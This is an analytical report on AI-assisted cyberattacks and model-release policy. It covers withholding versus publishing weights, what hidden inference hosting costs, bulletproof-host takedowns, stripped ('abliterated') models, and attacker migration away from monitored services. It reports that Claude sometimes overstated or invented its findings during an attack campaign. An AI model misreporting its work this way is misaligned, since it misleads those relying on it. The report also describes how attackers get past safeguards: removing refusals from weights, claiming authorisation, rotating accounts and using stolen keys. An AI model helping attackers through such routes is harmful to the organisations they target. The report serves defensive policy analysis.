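These experiments complicate the case for a head start, which helps organisations that update quickly but could leave others worse off than before. Defenders who use a restricted model to find thousands of flaws also publish thousands of fixes, and anyone slow to install them becomes easier to attack once a capable open-weight model is available. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then releasing them faster.

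### Who gets delayed

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns this question into a mathematical model of a lab whose AI model is useful for both attack and defence. The lab can keep the AI model behind controlled access, give it to chosen defenders first and publish it later, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with hardly any. For each option, the paper adds up the benefits and harms over time, giving less weight to later ones, and subtracts a one-off penalty for anything irreversible.

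When a lab withholds its model, sophisticated attackers can look for a substitute by stealing weights, copying a hosted model's answers, buying access through an intermediary or using a model released abroad. Ordinary defenders can look for one too, but often with less money and fewer options. Opportunistic attackers mostly wait until access is easy.

Under restriction, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find a substitute at a random time. Commey assumes a constant rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Commey's baseline uses assumed, not measured, rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers (an average wait of about 1.05 years) and 0.70 for defenders (about 1.43 years).

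After a year of restriction, about 61 percent of sophisticated attackers would have a substitute for the model, compared with 50 percent of defenders. Publishing the model at the start would have given everyone access, so the restriction would still be holding back about 39 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders. Commey proves that restriction holds back a larger share of defenders than of attackers whenever attackers find substitutes faster, provided that the model is equally useful to both.

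The result does not mean that the lab should publish. Opportunistic attackers, who may be numerous, have almost no substitutes, so publication gives them nearly the full benefit. Publication can also become the worse choice if an attacker does more damage with the AI model than a defender prevents, if few defenders would use it, or if permanently losing control of the weights does enough harm. It looks better if open access brings in many more defenders who cover different software. Commey tested thousands of combinations of inputs and found that each of the four policies was best for some of them. How often each was best depended strongly on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

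Serving defenders first succeeds only if the chosen defenders deploy their protection before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ, attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, and the release comes after τ years, the chance of this is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). With Commey's rate for attackers and a release after six months, defenders who need three months on average succeed about 74 percent of the time, and those who need a year succeed about 32 percent of the time. These deployment speeds are again invented, but they lead to the same conclusion as the simpler example.

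Two of Commey's assumptions don't fit dark inference providers well. The first is that attackers and defenders search for a substitute independently, but a release like GLM-5.3 gives both groups one on the same day. The second is a sharp line between sophisticated and opportunistic attackers, which depends on opportunistic attackers having no alternative when a model is restricted. If dark providers are common and good, restriction protects less against opportunistic attackers than Commey's analysis implies, and publishing the weights also adds less to what they can already do.

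### Was the delay necessary?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI and favours open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been released with open weights in April. GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of ability, its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert thought that people who had predicted disaster from open weights had made a testable claim and were on course to be wrong.

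A run of serious vulnerability disclosures, which people in the industry called "Black October", then affected widely used software such as GitLab. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) largely stood by the argument, but Lambert admitted to being nervous about it and no longer thought "fine" was the right word. Lambert now expected an expensive period in which the software industry would have to change how it works, but not the collapse of public infrastructure. One reason Lambert didn't expect a collapse was the Firefox experiment, since an attacker who has the exploit still has to get people to visit the malicious page and then take further steps to do real harm.

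Lambert is open about the uncertainty, but the argument uses what happened after GLM-5.3's release in August to judge what would have happened in April, before defenders had spent several months with Mythos and found those 10,000 vulnerabilities. A quiet September could mean that the danger was always exaggerated, or that the delay had removed some of it. A flood of disclosures in October could mean that defenders were working through the backlog or that attackers were finding more ways in, and disclosures alone don't show which model anyone used.

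Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also declines to pick a side, for more political reasons. He puts the general lag at about six months, says it has been stable for several years and expects it to continue. He expects criminals to use open-weight models for hacking and to cause perhaps billions of dollars in damage. But he thinks governments would ban open weights long before hacking brought down the internet, because societies hate paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly once one begins. He argues that campaigning for a ban now would use up political goodwill and probably fail, while waiting gives supporters of open models a chance to prove that defenders can cope.

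This depends on getting a warning that is bad enough to prompt action but not catastrophic. For hacking that seems likely, since attacks are frequent and most do limited damage. Alexander argues that a small attack should come first with biological weapons too, because most attempts by people outside governments have killed nobody, and AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. Alexander also gives the best objection, which is that attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might not be one while an attack would still be small enough to serve as a warning.

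A late ban would also work less well for biology than for hacking. Copies downloaded before the ban become less useful to hackers as people fix software flaws, but they would stay just as useful to someone making a pandemic virus.

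## Whether hidden hosting is cheap to run and hard to shut down

AISI found that open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. The best open-weight models need hardware that few attackers own, so most would have to rent access from a hidden host. That host has to cover its costs and stay online long enough for customers to rely on it.

### What one server costs

Running a model requires enough memory to hold all of its weights. GLM-5.2's 1.51-terabyte download uses 2 bytes for each of its 753 billion parameters. Rounding each one to 4 bits, or half a byte, should cut that to about 377 gigabytes. *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8*, a compressed version on Hugging Face, takes up 368 gigabytes, and its makers found no measurable loss of quality. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's H200 processors has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so the compressed model fits easily. Saxe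 predicted that attackers could run GLM-5.2 "on 8 H200s in a warehouse somewhere".

Kimi K3 is too big for one server. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out processors, puts the actual memory requirement at about 1.56 terabytes. The model uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, which saves a lot of computation, but all 2.8 trillion still have to be in memory.

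Eight processors rented at an illustrative $3 an hour each cost 8 × $3 × 730 hours, or about $17,500 a month. About 175 customers paying $100 a month would cover that. In general, an operator who rents n processors at r dollars an hour each needs 730nr/s customers paying s dollars a month to cover the rent. The first model in the table is the same size as the one the seller of Luciferus claims to run.

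| Model | Memory at 4 bits | H200s rented | Rent per month | Customers at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 billion parameters | 60 GB | 1 | $2,190 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | 368 GB | 8 | $17,520 | 175 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,560 GB | 16 | $35,040 | 350 |

Most lawful companies charge more than $3. Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026) listed rates from $3.49 to $6.87 in July. In October, Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) quoted $4.59 and put the largest cloud companies' rates at $10 or more. Both firms rent out processors and were comparing themselves with rivals. The host of GLM-5.2 would need about 268 customers at $4.59 and about 584 at $10. Jarvislabs also charges $2.29 for "spot" capacity, which a provider can take back at short notice. The host would then need 134 customers, but the service could go down in the middle of a customer's attack.

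Customers paying $100 would also have to be light users. The makers of the compressed GLM-5.2 say one server has room for a million tokens of work in progress. If that is its limit, ten customers could each run a 100,000-token task at once while the other 165 waited. A single run of The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, cost about $46 at Z.ai's prices, so $100 would buy only two runs. A host whose customers ran attacks all day would have to charge them far more or give them a smaller model.

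The known chatbot sellers don't seem to earn this kind of money. At list price, all the traffic Kriminal advertised would have brought in $1,840, less than a month's rent for a single H200. That may be why its operators buy answers from xAI instead of hosting a model. If all 571 of WormGPT 4's Telegram subscribers paid $50 a month, the seller would earn $28,550 a month, enough to host GLM-5.2. But following a Telegram channel is free, and most of them probably pay nothing. Hidden hosts also have to compete with resellers who offer the labs' own models at up to 90 percent off.

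SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of renting an H100, an older Nvidia processor, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

However, a given level of ability needs less and less hardware. GLM-5.3 is the same size as GLM-5.2, with about a quarter as many parameters as Kimi K3, yet in August it matched Kimi K3 on a general index of ability, according to SemiAnalysis. It may also be better at hacking. In an Anthropic test of whether models could take control of a running program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent of attempts and Kimi K3 in none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined known bugs into a working attack for about $20. An operator who chose GLM-5.3 over Kimi K3 in August would have halved the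 rent and lost little ability. If a model of that ability ever fits on one H200, 22 customers will be enough to pay for it.

A ransomware group that runs a model for itself needs no customers. For a group like Scattered Spider, with its $100 million in ransoms, $17,500 a month is a minor expense. State attackers face none of these limits, because an intelligence service can buy its own processors, doesn't need to advertise or take money from strangers, and is safe from the local police.

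### How bulletproof hosts survive

Bulletproof web hosts have been selling a similar service for years, and their history gives some idea of what governments could do about hidden AI hosts. Their selling point is that they refuse to act on complaints. The Australian government's *Bulletproof hosting providers* says many lease addresses and servers from legitimate companies, which may not know whom they are supplying. They often change their customers' internet addresses so that investigators lose track. The guidance calls the word "bulletproof" "pure marketing", because these hosts are as easy to disrupt as any others.

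*Bulletproof Hosting* (Arnold, 2026) says a bulletproof host needs data-centre space, connections to network carriers, and older-format (IPv4) internet addresses, which are so scarce that new hosts usually lease them from brokers. Spamhaus concentrates on the brokers and carriers because their services are essential, hard to replace and sold by a limited number of companies. It puts a bulletproof host's addresses on a blocklist used to refuse traffic from them. If a supplier keeps serving such hosts, Spamhaus lists the supplier's networks too.

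Even the most stubborn suppliers eventually give in, according to Arnold. This account may be flattering, since Spamhaus runs the blocklist and Arnold gives no figures. Arnold does acknowledge that a few careless or dishonest suppliers can keep a host in business. Some hosts register shell companies in the United Kingdom and certain American states, and some suppliers set up decoy firms to keep serving them.

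Police action can do more damage at once. On 27 October 2026, prosecutors announced that they had seized the website of Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host that advertised on crime forums. Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*, reports that Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the illicit payments that researchers traced to bulletproof hosts that year. The US Department of Justice's *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) describes Virtualine's "additional protection plan", which promised that if the police sent an official request about a customer, the company would move the customer's server to another shell company and switch it back on.

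In the Netherlands, police removed dozens of Virtualine's machines from a data centre. This took hundreds of virtual servers offline and gave the police data on more than 3,000 customers, according to Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*.

Within hours of the FBI seizure, Virtualine posted a letter on a second website saying it could rebrand in a day or less. Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026) adds that parts of its network stayed reachable, but its connections had shrunk to a level that usually means serious trouble. TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, cautioned that the operation had disrupted Virtualine but had not shut it down (quoted in Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026)).

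Such disruption is common. Silent Push, a company that tracks these networks, counted 50 bulletproof hosts that had lost their network identifiers in the previous 12 months. Other networks use these numbers to route traffic to a host, which can get a new one in two to five business days. The trade as a whole survives, but its customers face sudden outages and the risk that police will obtain their host's records.

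The effect of sanctions is harder to judge. In July 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned First VPN Service and its administrator. The service, which had hidden the origin of ransomware groups' traffic since 2014, was not a bulletproof host but depended on similar suppliers. European and North American authorities had already dismantled it in May, so the sanctions didn't close it. According to the Treasury, the administrator had used false names to buy from companies that might otherwise have refused (The Hacker News, *U.S. Sanctions First VPN Service and Malware Cryptor Seller Over Ransomware Support*, 2026). Sanctions against a named person have little effect on suppliers who don't know they are dealing with that person.

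### Where the comparison breaks down

Processors are much harder to find than web servers. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the companies it asked had none left. Some large providers no longer rented out single servers, which are what a small hidden host would want. Most providers preferred contracts of at least a year, and they could choose their customers. SemiAnalysis helps clients find processors and sells data about the market, so it gains from talk of a shortage. But Jarvislabs was still warning in October that "available" on a price list often meant a waiting list. An AI host that loses its machines might wait much longer to replace them than a web host, which can lease others within days.

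The shortage also gives hidden hosts a way to get computing capacity, since some renters have started to sublet part of theirs. The cloud company may have checked the original renter, but it knows nothing about the subtenant.

Anyone who keeps a spare copy of the weights can load it onto a new machine after a raid. Customers who were only sending prompts can also switch easily to another host, if one exists. A criminal whose website was on a seized server would have to rebuild it. A raid on one AI host would therefore reduce the total supply by less than that host's size suggests if other hosts had spare processors, and by much more if they were already full.

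The biggest difference is that victims never connect to the AI host. A phishing page has an address that its victims can report and Spamhaus can block. A hidden AI host sends its answers to the attacker, who attacks from a different machine, so nothing in the victim's logs leads back to the host. Virtualine had to ignore complaints from the police in three countries, but a hidden AI host would rarely get any. Such a host also needs only one internet connection, not a stock of scarce addresses. The pressure on network suppliers that Arnold describes would therefore achieve much less.

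But a host that needs 175 customers has to advertise, and investigators can pose as buyers. A host with a few rich and trusted customers could avoid advertising, but it would do little to help unskilled attackers.

### Processors and payments

Companies that rent out processors are the nearest equivalent to the address brokers that Spamhaus targets. Hidden hosts need processors to run large models, and a limited number of companies rent them out. But a rental company can't easily tell a hidden host from a lawful inference business, since both keep their machines busy and exchange traffic with many customers. It has to rely on identity checks, which are usually light. An operator who buys a server avoids even those checks, but would lose a large investment in a police raid.

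Payments leave more evidence. Virtualine offered bitcoin addresses that supposedly let criminals pay without anyone flagging the money, yet investigators linked its addresses to ransomware groups, and the police seized some of its cryptocurrency. A hidden AI host could take bitcoin too, but it would also have to pay monthly rent to a processor company, which may want a bank transfer or a card. Kriminal's links to its suppliers' billing pages helped reveal who the suppliers were. Anyone renting processors has similar bills, and a company with no visible business is easier to notice when it pays $17,500 a month than when it pays for a web server.

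Both kinds of pressure work best against operators of large models, who need many processors and a steady income. They would have little effect on someone who serves a small model from a machine at home.

### Stripped models on public hubs

Officials could also try to cut off the supply of models with their safeguards removed. "Abliteration" removes safeguards by altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. In May 2026, an NPR report carried by WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, found more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. By July, the site had more than 6,500 models with that label or a similar one, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

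In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), Garcia, May and colleagues at the security company 10a Labs counted more models because they included other methods and repackaged copies. They found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies published between January 2024 and early March 2026. These totals are approximate because an AI model sorted the search results and no person checked its accuracy. However, the growth is too large to be explained by sorting errors. People published about 89 new originals a month until a tool that automates uncensoring appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

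Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. A model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either, and the site has enforced the policy unevenly. In 2025, Lin and colleagues found that only 16.5 percent of the uncensored models they identified were flagged for violating it. In early October 2026, the company took down a stripped GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November, Stokel-Walker found another stripped GLM-5.3 from the same creator still on the site, available to anyone who accepted some conditions. Models from other creators were still openly marketed for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about the difference in treatment. If it judges models mainly by how their creators advertise them, a creator can get around the rule by choosing a less explicit name.

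Removal also comes late. On average, other users had repackaged each original 2.4 times, often under separate accounts and on other sites. Three accounts made 52 percent of the copies, so Garcia and colleagues suggest that targeting a few redistributors would do more than targeting the 1,055 or more people who produce the originals. One of those three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. Garcia and colleagues say its models survive elsewhere but don't count how many.

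A hidden host needs to download a model only once. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, notes that a large private deployment can show up as a single download, and that people also get models from other platforms such as ModelScope. Taking down a model file does not affect hosts that have already saved it, and it does not stop an operator from downloading the official GLM-5.3 and removing the refusals. Anthropic's researchers did this in their tests, and the refusal rate fell to 6 percent, according to Tom's Hardware.

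Removal could have more effect on casual users. About 41 percent of the models in the 10a Labs study had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or an ordinary graphics card. The researchers also found 1,643 programs on GitHub built around uncensored models, a quarter of them explicitly malicious. The number of new such programs rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the automated tool came out, when Ollama was making uncensored models easier to install. This suggests that people use whatever is convenient, and that removing models from the most convenient sites would deter some of them even if copies survived. Removal would also inconvenience security testers and researchers who use these models lawfully. The developer of the automated tool told NPR about work to keep the tool available if the hubs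 begin removing stripped models.

Customers may not need the file, however. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that openly sells access to a stripped GLM-5.3 through a web page and an API. The company presents the service as a tool for security testers and offers an optional moderation layer, but it has no robust identity checks yet. An attacker willing to trust such a company with prompts has no reason to look for a hidden host. Because the company operates openly, a government could require it to vet its customers. Those who failed the checks might then turn to hidden hosts, which would need enough revenue from them to keep their servers running.

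## Whether attackers leave monitored services

Hidden hosts need customers who want to get away from services that keep records and close accounts. An attacker who loses an account with a lab can stop using AI, open another account, or use AI somewhere else.

Saxe expects attackers to leave monitored services and carry on much as before. Supporters of restriction also expect some attackers to move, but to worse models, which would mean fewer successful attacks overall. Providers' controls work best if attackers keep coming back, because the provider then gets another chance to catch them.

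### Attackers who stay

In September 2025, Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic disclosed the campaign that November and described it as the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* notes that the attackers had to build their own software around Claude for the campaign, and that Claude sometimes overstated or invented its findings.

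A state-backed group used a monitored model when it could presumably have run an open-weight one on its own machines. This counts against Saxe's premise that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models. But AISI estimated that the open-weight models of that period were six to ten months behind closed ones at hacking, and the gap has since narrowed, so the same group might now choose an open-weight model.

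Some Chinese groups were still using American models in 2026. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that a group it calls Slime22 had used Claude Code inside the systems of a Taiwanese technology company, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The security firm CyCraft found that a start-up with about ten employees that sold hacking tools to at least four groups had consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank.

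Attackers who stay often plan for bans. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes Russian-speaking malware developers who used each account for one session, made a small improvement to their code and then abandoned the account. Closing an account does little to disrupt such a user. Once the ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's September 2026 report had stolen API keys from their victims, they switched to those keys and used one for about three weeks.

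Other attackers use models from several labs. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) summarises a Google report on a China-linked espionage group that used a tool for switching between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. If Anthropic banned this group, Anthropic would see it leave, but the group would still be on two other monitored services.

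A ransomware attacker in Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* told the victim's negotiators that the break-in had used frontier AI models. The claim is weak evidence, since an extortionist benefits from sounding formidable.

### Attackers who use open-weight models

In June 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group identified APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using malware that gets instructions from a language model while running on the victim's computer. The malware is usually called LameHug, though Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it sent its requests to open-weight models on Hugging Face. APT28 therefore used open-weight models through a legitimate company, which could have cancelled its access.

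The clearest reports of a preference for open-weight models concern Chinese hackers. In August 2026, TeamT5 said that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. It said DeepSeek was especially popular because it was cheap, fairly powerful and had weak safeguards. TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs showing hackers using DeepSeek throughout their operations, but it could not always identify the model. In one attack on a Taiwanese company's email system, it could say only that the model was Chinese and probably DeepSeek.

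Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said hackers still wanted Western models but found their guardrails much harder to get past. That supports the idea that safeguards push attackers away. However, Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in China, so a Chinese hacker who uses DeepSeek may never have had an account with either company.

The same difficulty affects the most detailed record of one attacker's choice of models, a case Unit 42 published in July 2026. The operator, based in Zhuhai, China, ran automated attacks with DeepSeek through the company's official API. The operator also set up OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, and sent their traffic through a reseller to make it harder to trace. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

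Unit 42 thinks the American providers' controls probably led the operator to choose DeepSeek. That is plausible, but the recovered files don't establish it. The Claude Code history contained only ten entries, mostly connection tests, and the Codex conversations were missing. The files also don't show whether OpenAI closed the account before or after the operator settled on DeepSeek. The automated attacks failed to break into anything, while the operator succeeded against other targets by hand.

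A suspected Chinese espionage group did much better with open-weight models in August and September. It used Cairn, a free program that lets an AI model plan and carry out a break-in with little human help. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that the group ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and got into or took data from 10 of them. The group used GLM-5.2 for 13 operations and two versions of DeepSeek V4 for the other 12, and none of the models refused.

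This group seems to have cared about model capability, because when the smaller DeepSeek model failed against a target, the attackers tried again with the larger one. It is unclear who ran the models. The attackers' server in Hong Kong hosted Cairn, but Cairn could have sent its requests to the developers' own APIs, another inference provider or a private machine.

Deepwatch, a security company, describes another suspected Chinese campaign that combined DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Code. Claude Code is a program on the user's computer that can work with other companies' models, so its presence doesn't prove that any request reached Anthropic's monitored models.

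| Attacker | Model | Who ran the model | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-backed hackers, 2025 | Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic's monitoring |
| APT28, 2025 | Open-weight | A legitimate host, through Hugging Face | Google's investigation |
| Operator in Zhuhai, 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Files the operator exposed by accident |
| Suspected Chinese group using Cairn, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 | Unknown | Records of the attackers' operations |
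| Suspected Chinese group in North America, 2026 | Open-weight | The attackers, in victims' cloud accounts | Google's investigation |

Only the last of these attackers clearly worked where no AI company could see it. That group is still researching how to run open models locally, according to Google's report as quoted by Gizmodo. None of the five cases includes evidence that the attacker bought from a hidden host. The operator in Zhuhai avoided American safeguards by using DeepSeek's API, and DeepSeek could log and ban such users if it chose to or if the Chinese government required it.

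### What forum users say they want

ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* found more interest in mainstream and uncensored open-weight models than in AI built for crime. ReliaQuest read posts on criminal forums, but it doesn't report how many posts or forums it read or how it chose them. It sells security services, so it benefits when companies worry about criminals using AI.

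Forum users still wanted the labs' best models for high-quality answers and deep research, and traded prompts meant to get past the safeguards. But ReliaQuest thinks their more lasting preference is shifting to uncensored versions of models such as Qwen and Mistral. These are weaker, but they behave predictably, can run privately and don't depend on a company that might end the session. One Russian-speaking user complained that the censorship in GPT models grew stronger with every update and had made them unusable.

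Other users wanted to keep using the labs' models and were willing to pay for accounts with fewer blocks. One called the labs' schemes for vetted security professionals the "only stable option", better than the smarter but more restricted Fable 5. Several people asked how to get such an account, and one claimed to have already paid $500. A seller then advertised them at $140 and gradually raised the price to as much as $600, citing high demand. ReliaQuest could not verify that the accounts existed. If they did, some criminals were willing to pay several times the monthly price of most underground chatbots for a less restricted closed model.

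ReliaQuest concludes that even imperfect guardrails are worth having, because they push attackers towards weaker or less reliable models. This is close to the argument for restriction. But the conclusion relies on forum posts, which are a poor guide to what attackers use, because somebody who already runs a good model privately has little reason to ask strangers for help.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers saw similar talk soon after GLM-5.2 came out, with hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy it was to get past its safeguards. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, said that attackers could now build their own tools with GLM-5.2 instead of buying malicious chatbots or stolen API keys. If so, underground sellers, as well as the labs, could lose customers to the model. Most attackers would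 still need somebody to run it for them.

### Gangs and governments

In a later interview with ChinaTalk, Saxe suggested that criminals might be slow to move because gangs, like any business, take time to adopt new tools. Saxe sees no reason to expect a ransomware gang in Belarus to adopt AI faster than the consulting firm Deloitte. A seller of unmonitored AI would still fit easily into the ransomware industry, which is already made up of specialised businesses: some write the malware, others break into networks and sell the access, and others use that access to extort the victim.

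Many gangs also have little need for the strongest models. They mostly rely on tricking people, which Saxe says worked well even when phishing emails were written in bad English. A gang that only wants better translation can use an old or small model, so neither a ban nor a restriction on the newest models would affect it much.

Saxe and other researchers disagree about whether hardware keeps attackers on hosted services. Saxe thinks hardware is a minor obstacle, because a machine that fits in a bedroom can already run a model with about a trillion parameters. TeamT5 had seen no attack that used Kimi K3, and thought hackers found it too expensive to run. According to Help Net Security, Google's September report also called the cost of premium models and powerful computers one of the main barriers for attackers. These views are partly compatible, because Kimi K3 is almost three times the size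 of the model Saxe has in mind, and one machine in a bedroom could not serve many customers or run many attacks at once.

Governments have more to gain from running their own models. Saxe expects them to further train open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 for hacking, and imagines a programme spending $100 million to $1 billion on this. A state that did so would lose less by giving up American models, and might end up with a model better suited to attacks. Saxe thinks countries with second- or third-rate hacking programmes could benefit most, because the best programmes already have skilled people.

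This is a forecast, and the behaviour of the group that used Cairn doesn't confirm it. That group got the models to cooperate by telling them the work was authorised, which required no training, so some state-linked attackers may already be satisfied with the public versions.

### Why the known cases can mislead

Labs report the misuse they catch on their own services. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign only because it took place on a platform where the company had people looking for abuse. A lab's report is therefore good evidence that some attackers use its models, but it can't show how many have left.

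Suppose a lab bans 100 attackers and later links 30 of them to new accounts. The other 70 may have stopped using AI, moved to a hidden host or returned without the lab recognising them. The lab's records would look the same in each case.

Counting known cases across all services doesn't solve the problem, because monitored attackers are easier to find. To use invented numbers again, suppose 1,000 attackers use monitored models and another 1,000 run models privately. If investigators find 20 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second, they will know of 200 monitored attackers and 10 private ones. About 95 percent of the known cases would then involve monitored models, even though the two groups are the same size. In general:

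true ratio of private to monitored attackers = known ratio × (detection rate for monitored ÷ detection rate for private)

Nobody knows either detection rate. Investigators mostly learn about attackers' own systems when the attackers make mistakes. The operator in Zhuhai was exposed when the AI agent put an entire work folder on the open internet. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes three more such discoveries. Amazon found a Cairn control panel with no password, the security company NorForge found more than 20 exposed panels, and Gambit Security reconstructed a campaign from an attacker's server. This evidence leaves out attackers who protect their servers. The labs' reports have a similar gap because they don't cover attackers who avoid the labs.

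Victims' reports avoid part of this bias, because a victim can notice an attack wherever the model runs. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that by November 2026 CISA had responded to many American incidents involving automated hacking programs such as Cairn. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. But CISA gave no total or breakdown by model, and victims can rarely tell from their logs which model an attacker used.

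### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be to track attackers after a ban. Labs and companies that host open-weight models could share banned attackers' identifying details and count how many reappear elsewhere within, say, three months. The closest case so far is the biology platform in Anthropic's September report. After a ban, it sent more permissive models only the questions that Claude would refuse. A count of who stayed and who left would miss a partial move like this.

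Anyone counting the attackers who move would also need to measure how well they do afterwards. If a lab bans 100 attackers who each carry out one successful attack a month, 30 might give up and 70 might move to open-weight models. Those 70 would still carry out 70 successful attacks a month if the new models worked just as well, but 35 if the new models halved their success rate. The same number of attackers move in both cases, but the first result would give much more support to Saxe's view and the second to restriction.

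The evidence on success rates is too limited to choose between them. The group that breached 10 organisations shows that open-weight models can work well against ordinary weaknesses such as poor passwords and old, unpatched flaws, but nobody has compared its results with what the same attackers would have achieved with Claude. TeamT5's finding that attacks more than doubled doesn't show that bans fail to reduce activity, because models improved and more attackers adopted them over the same period.

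Researchers could learn more by comparing attacks before and after a lab tightened its controls, with attackers who had relied on other labs as a comparison group. The June shutdown of Fable is a poor test because it came days after the model's launch and days before the release of GLM-5.2. A new classifier on a model that attackers had used for months would be a better test, if incident responders recorded which model each attacker used whenever they could recover the logs.

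Underground prices might give an earlier indication. If stricter controls made stolen and vetted accounts more expensive and buyers kept paying, that would suggest attackers still preferred the labs' models. If the price of those accounts fell while hidden hosts gained customers, attackers would probably be leaving. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* says Google's November report described resale of unauthorised access to strong models as a continuing trend, so there is still some demand for them. Advertised prices alone aren't enough to show whether attackers are leaving, because a seller can list a nonexistent account for $600.
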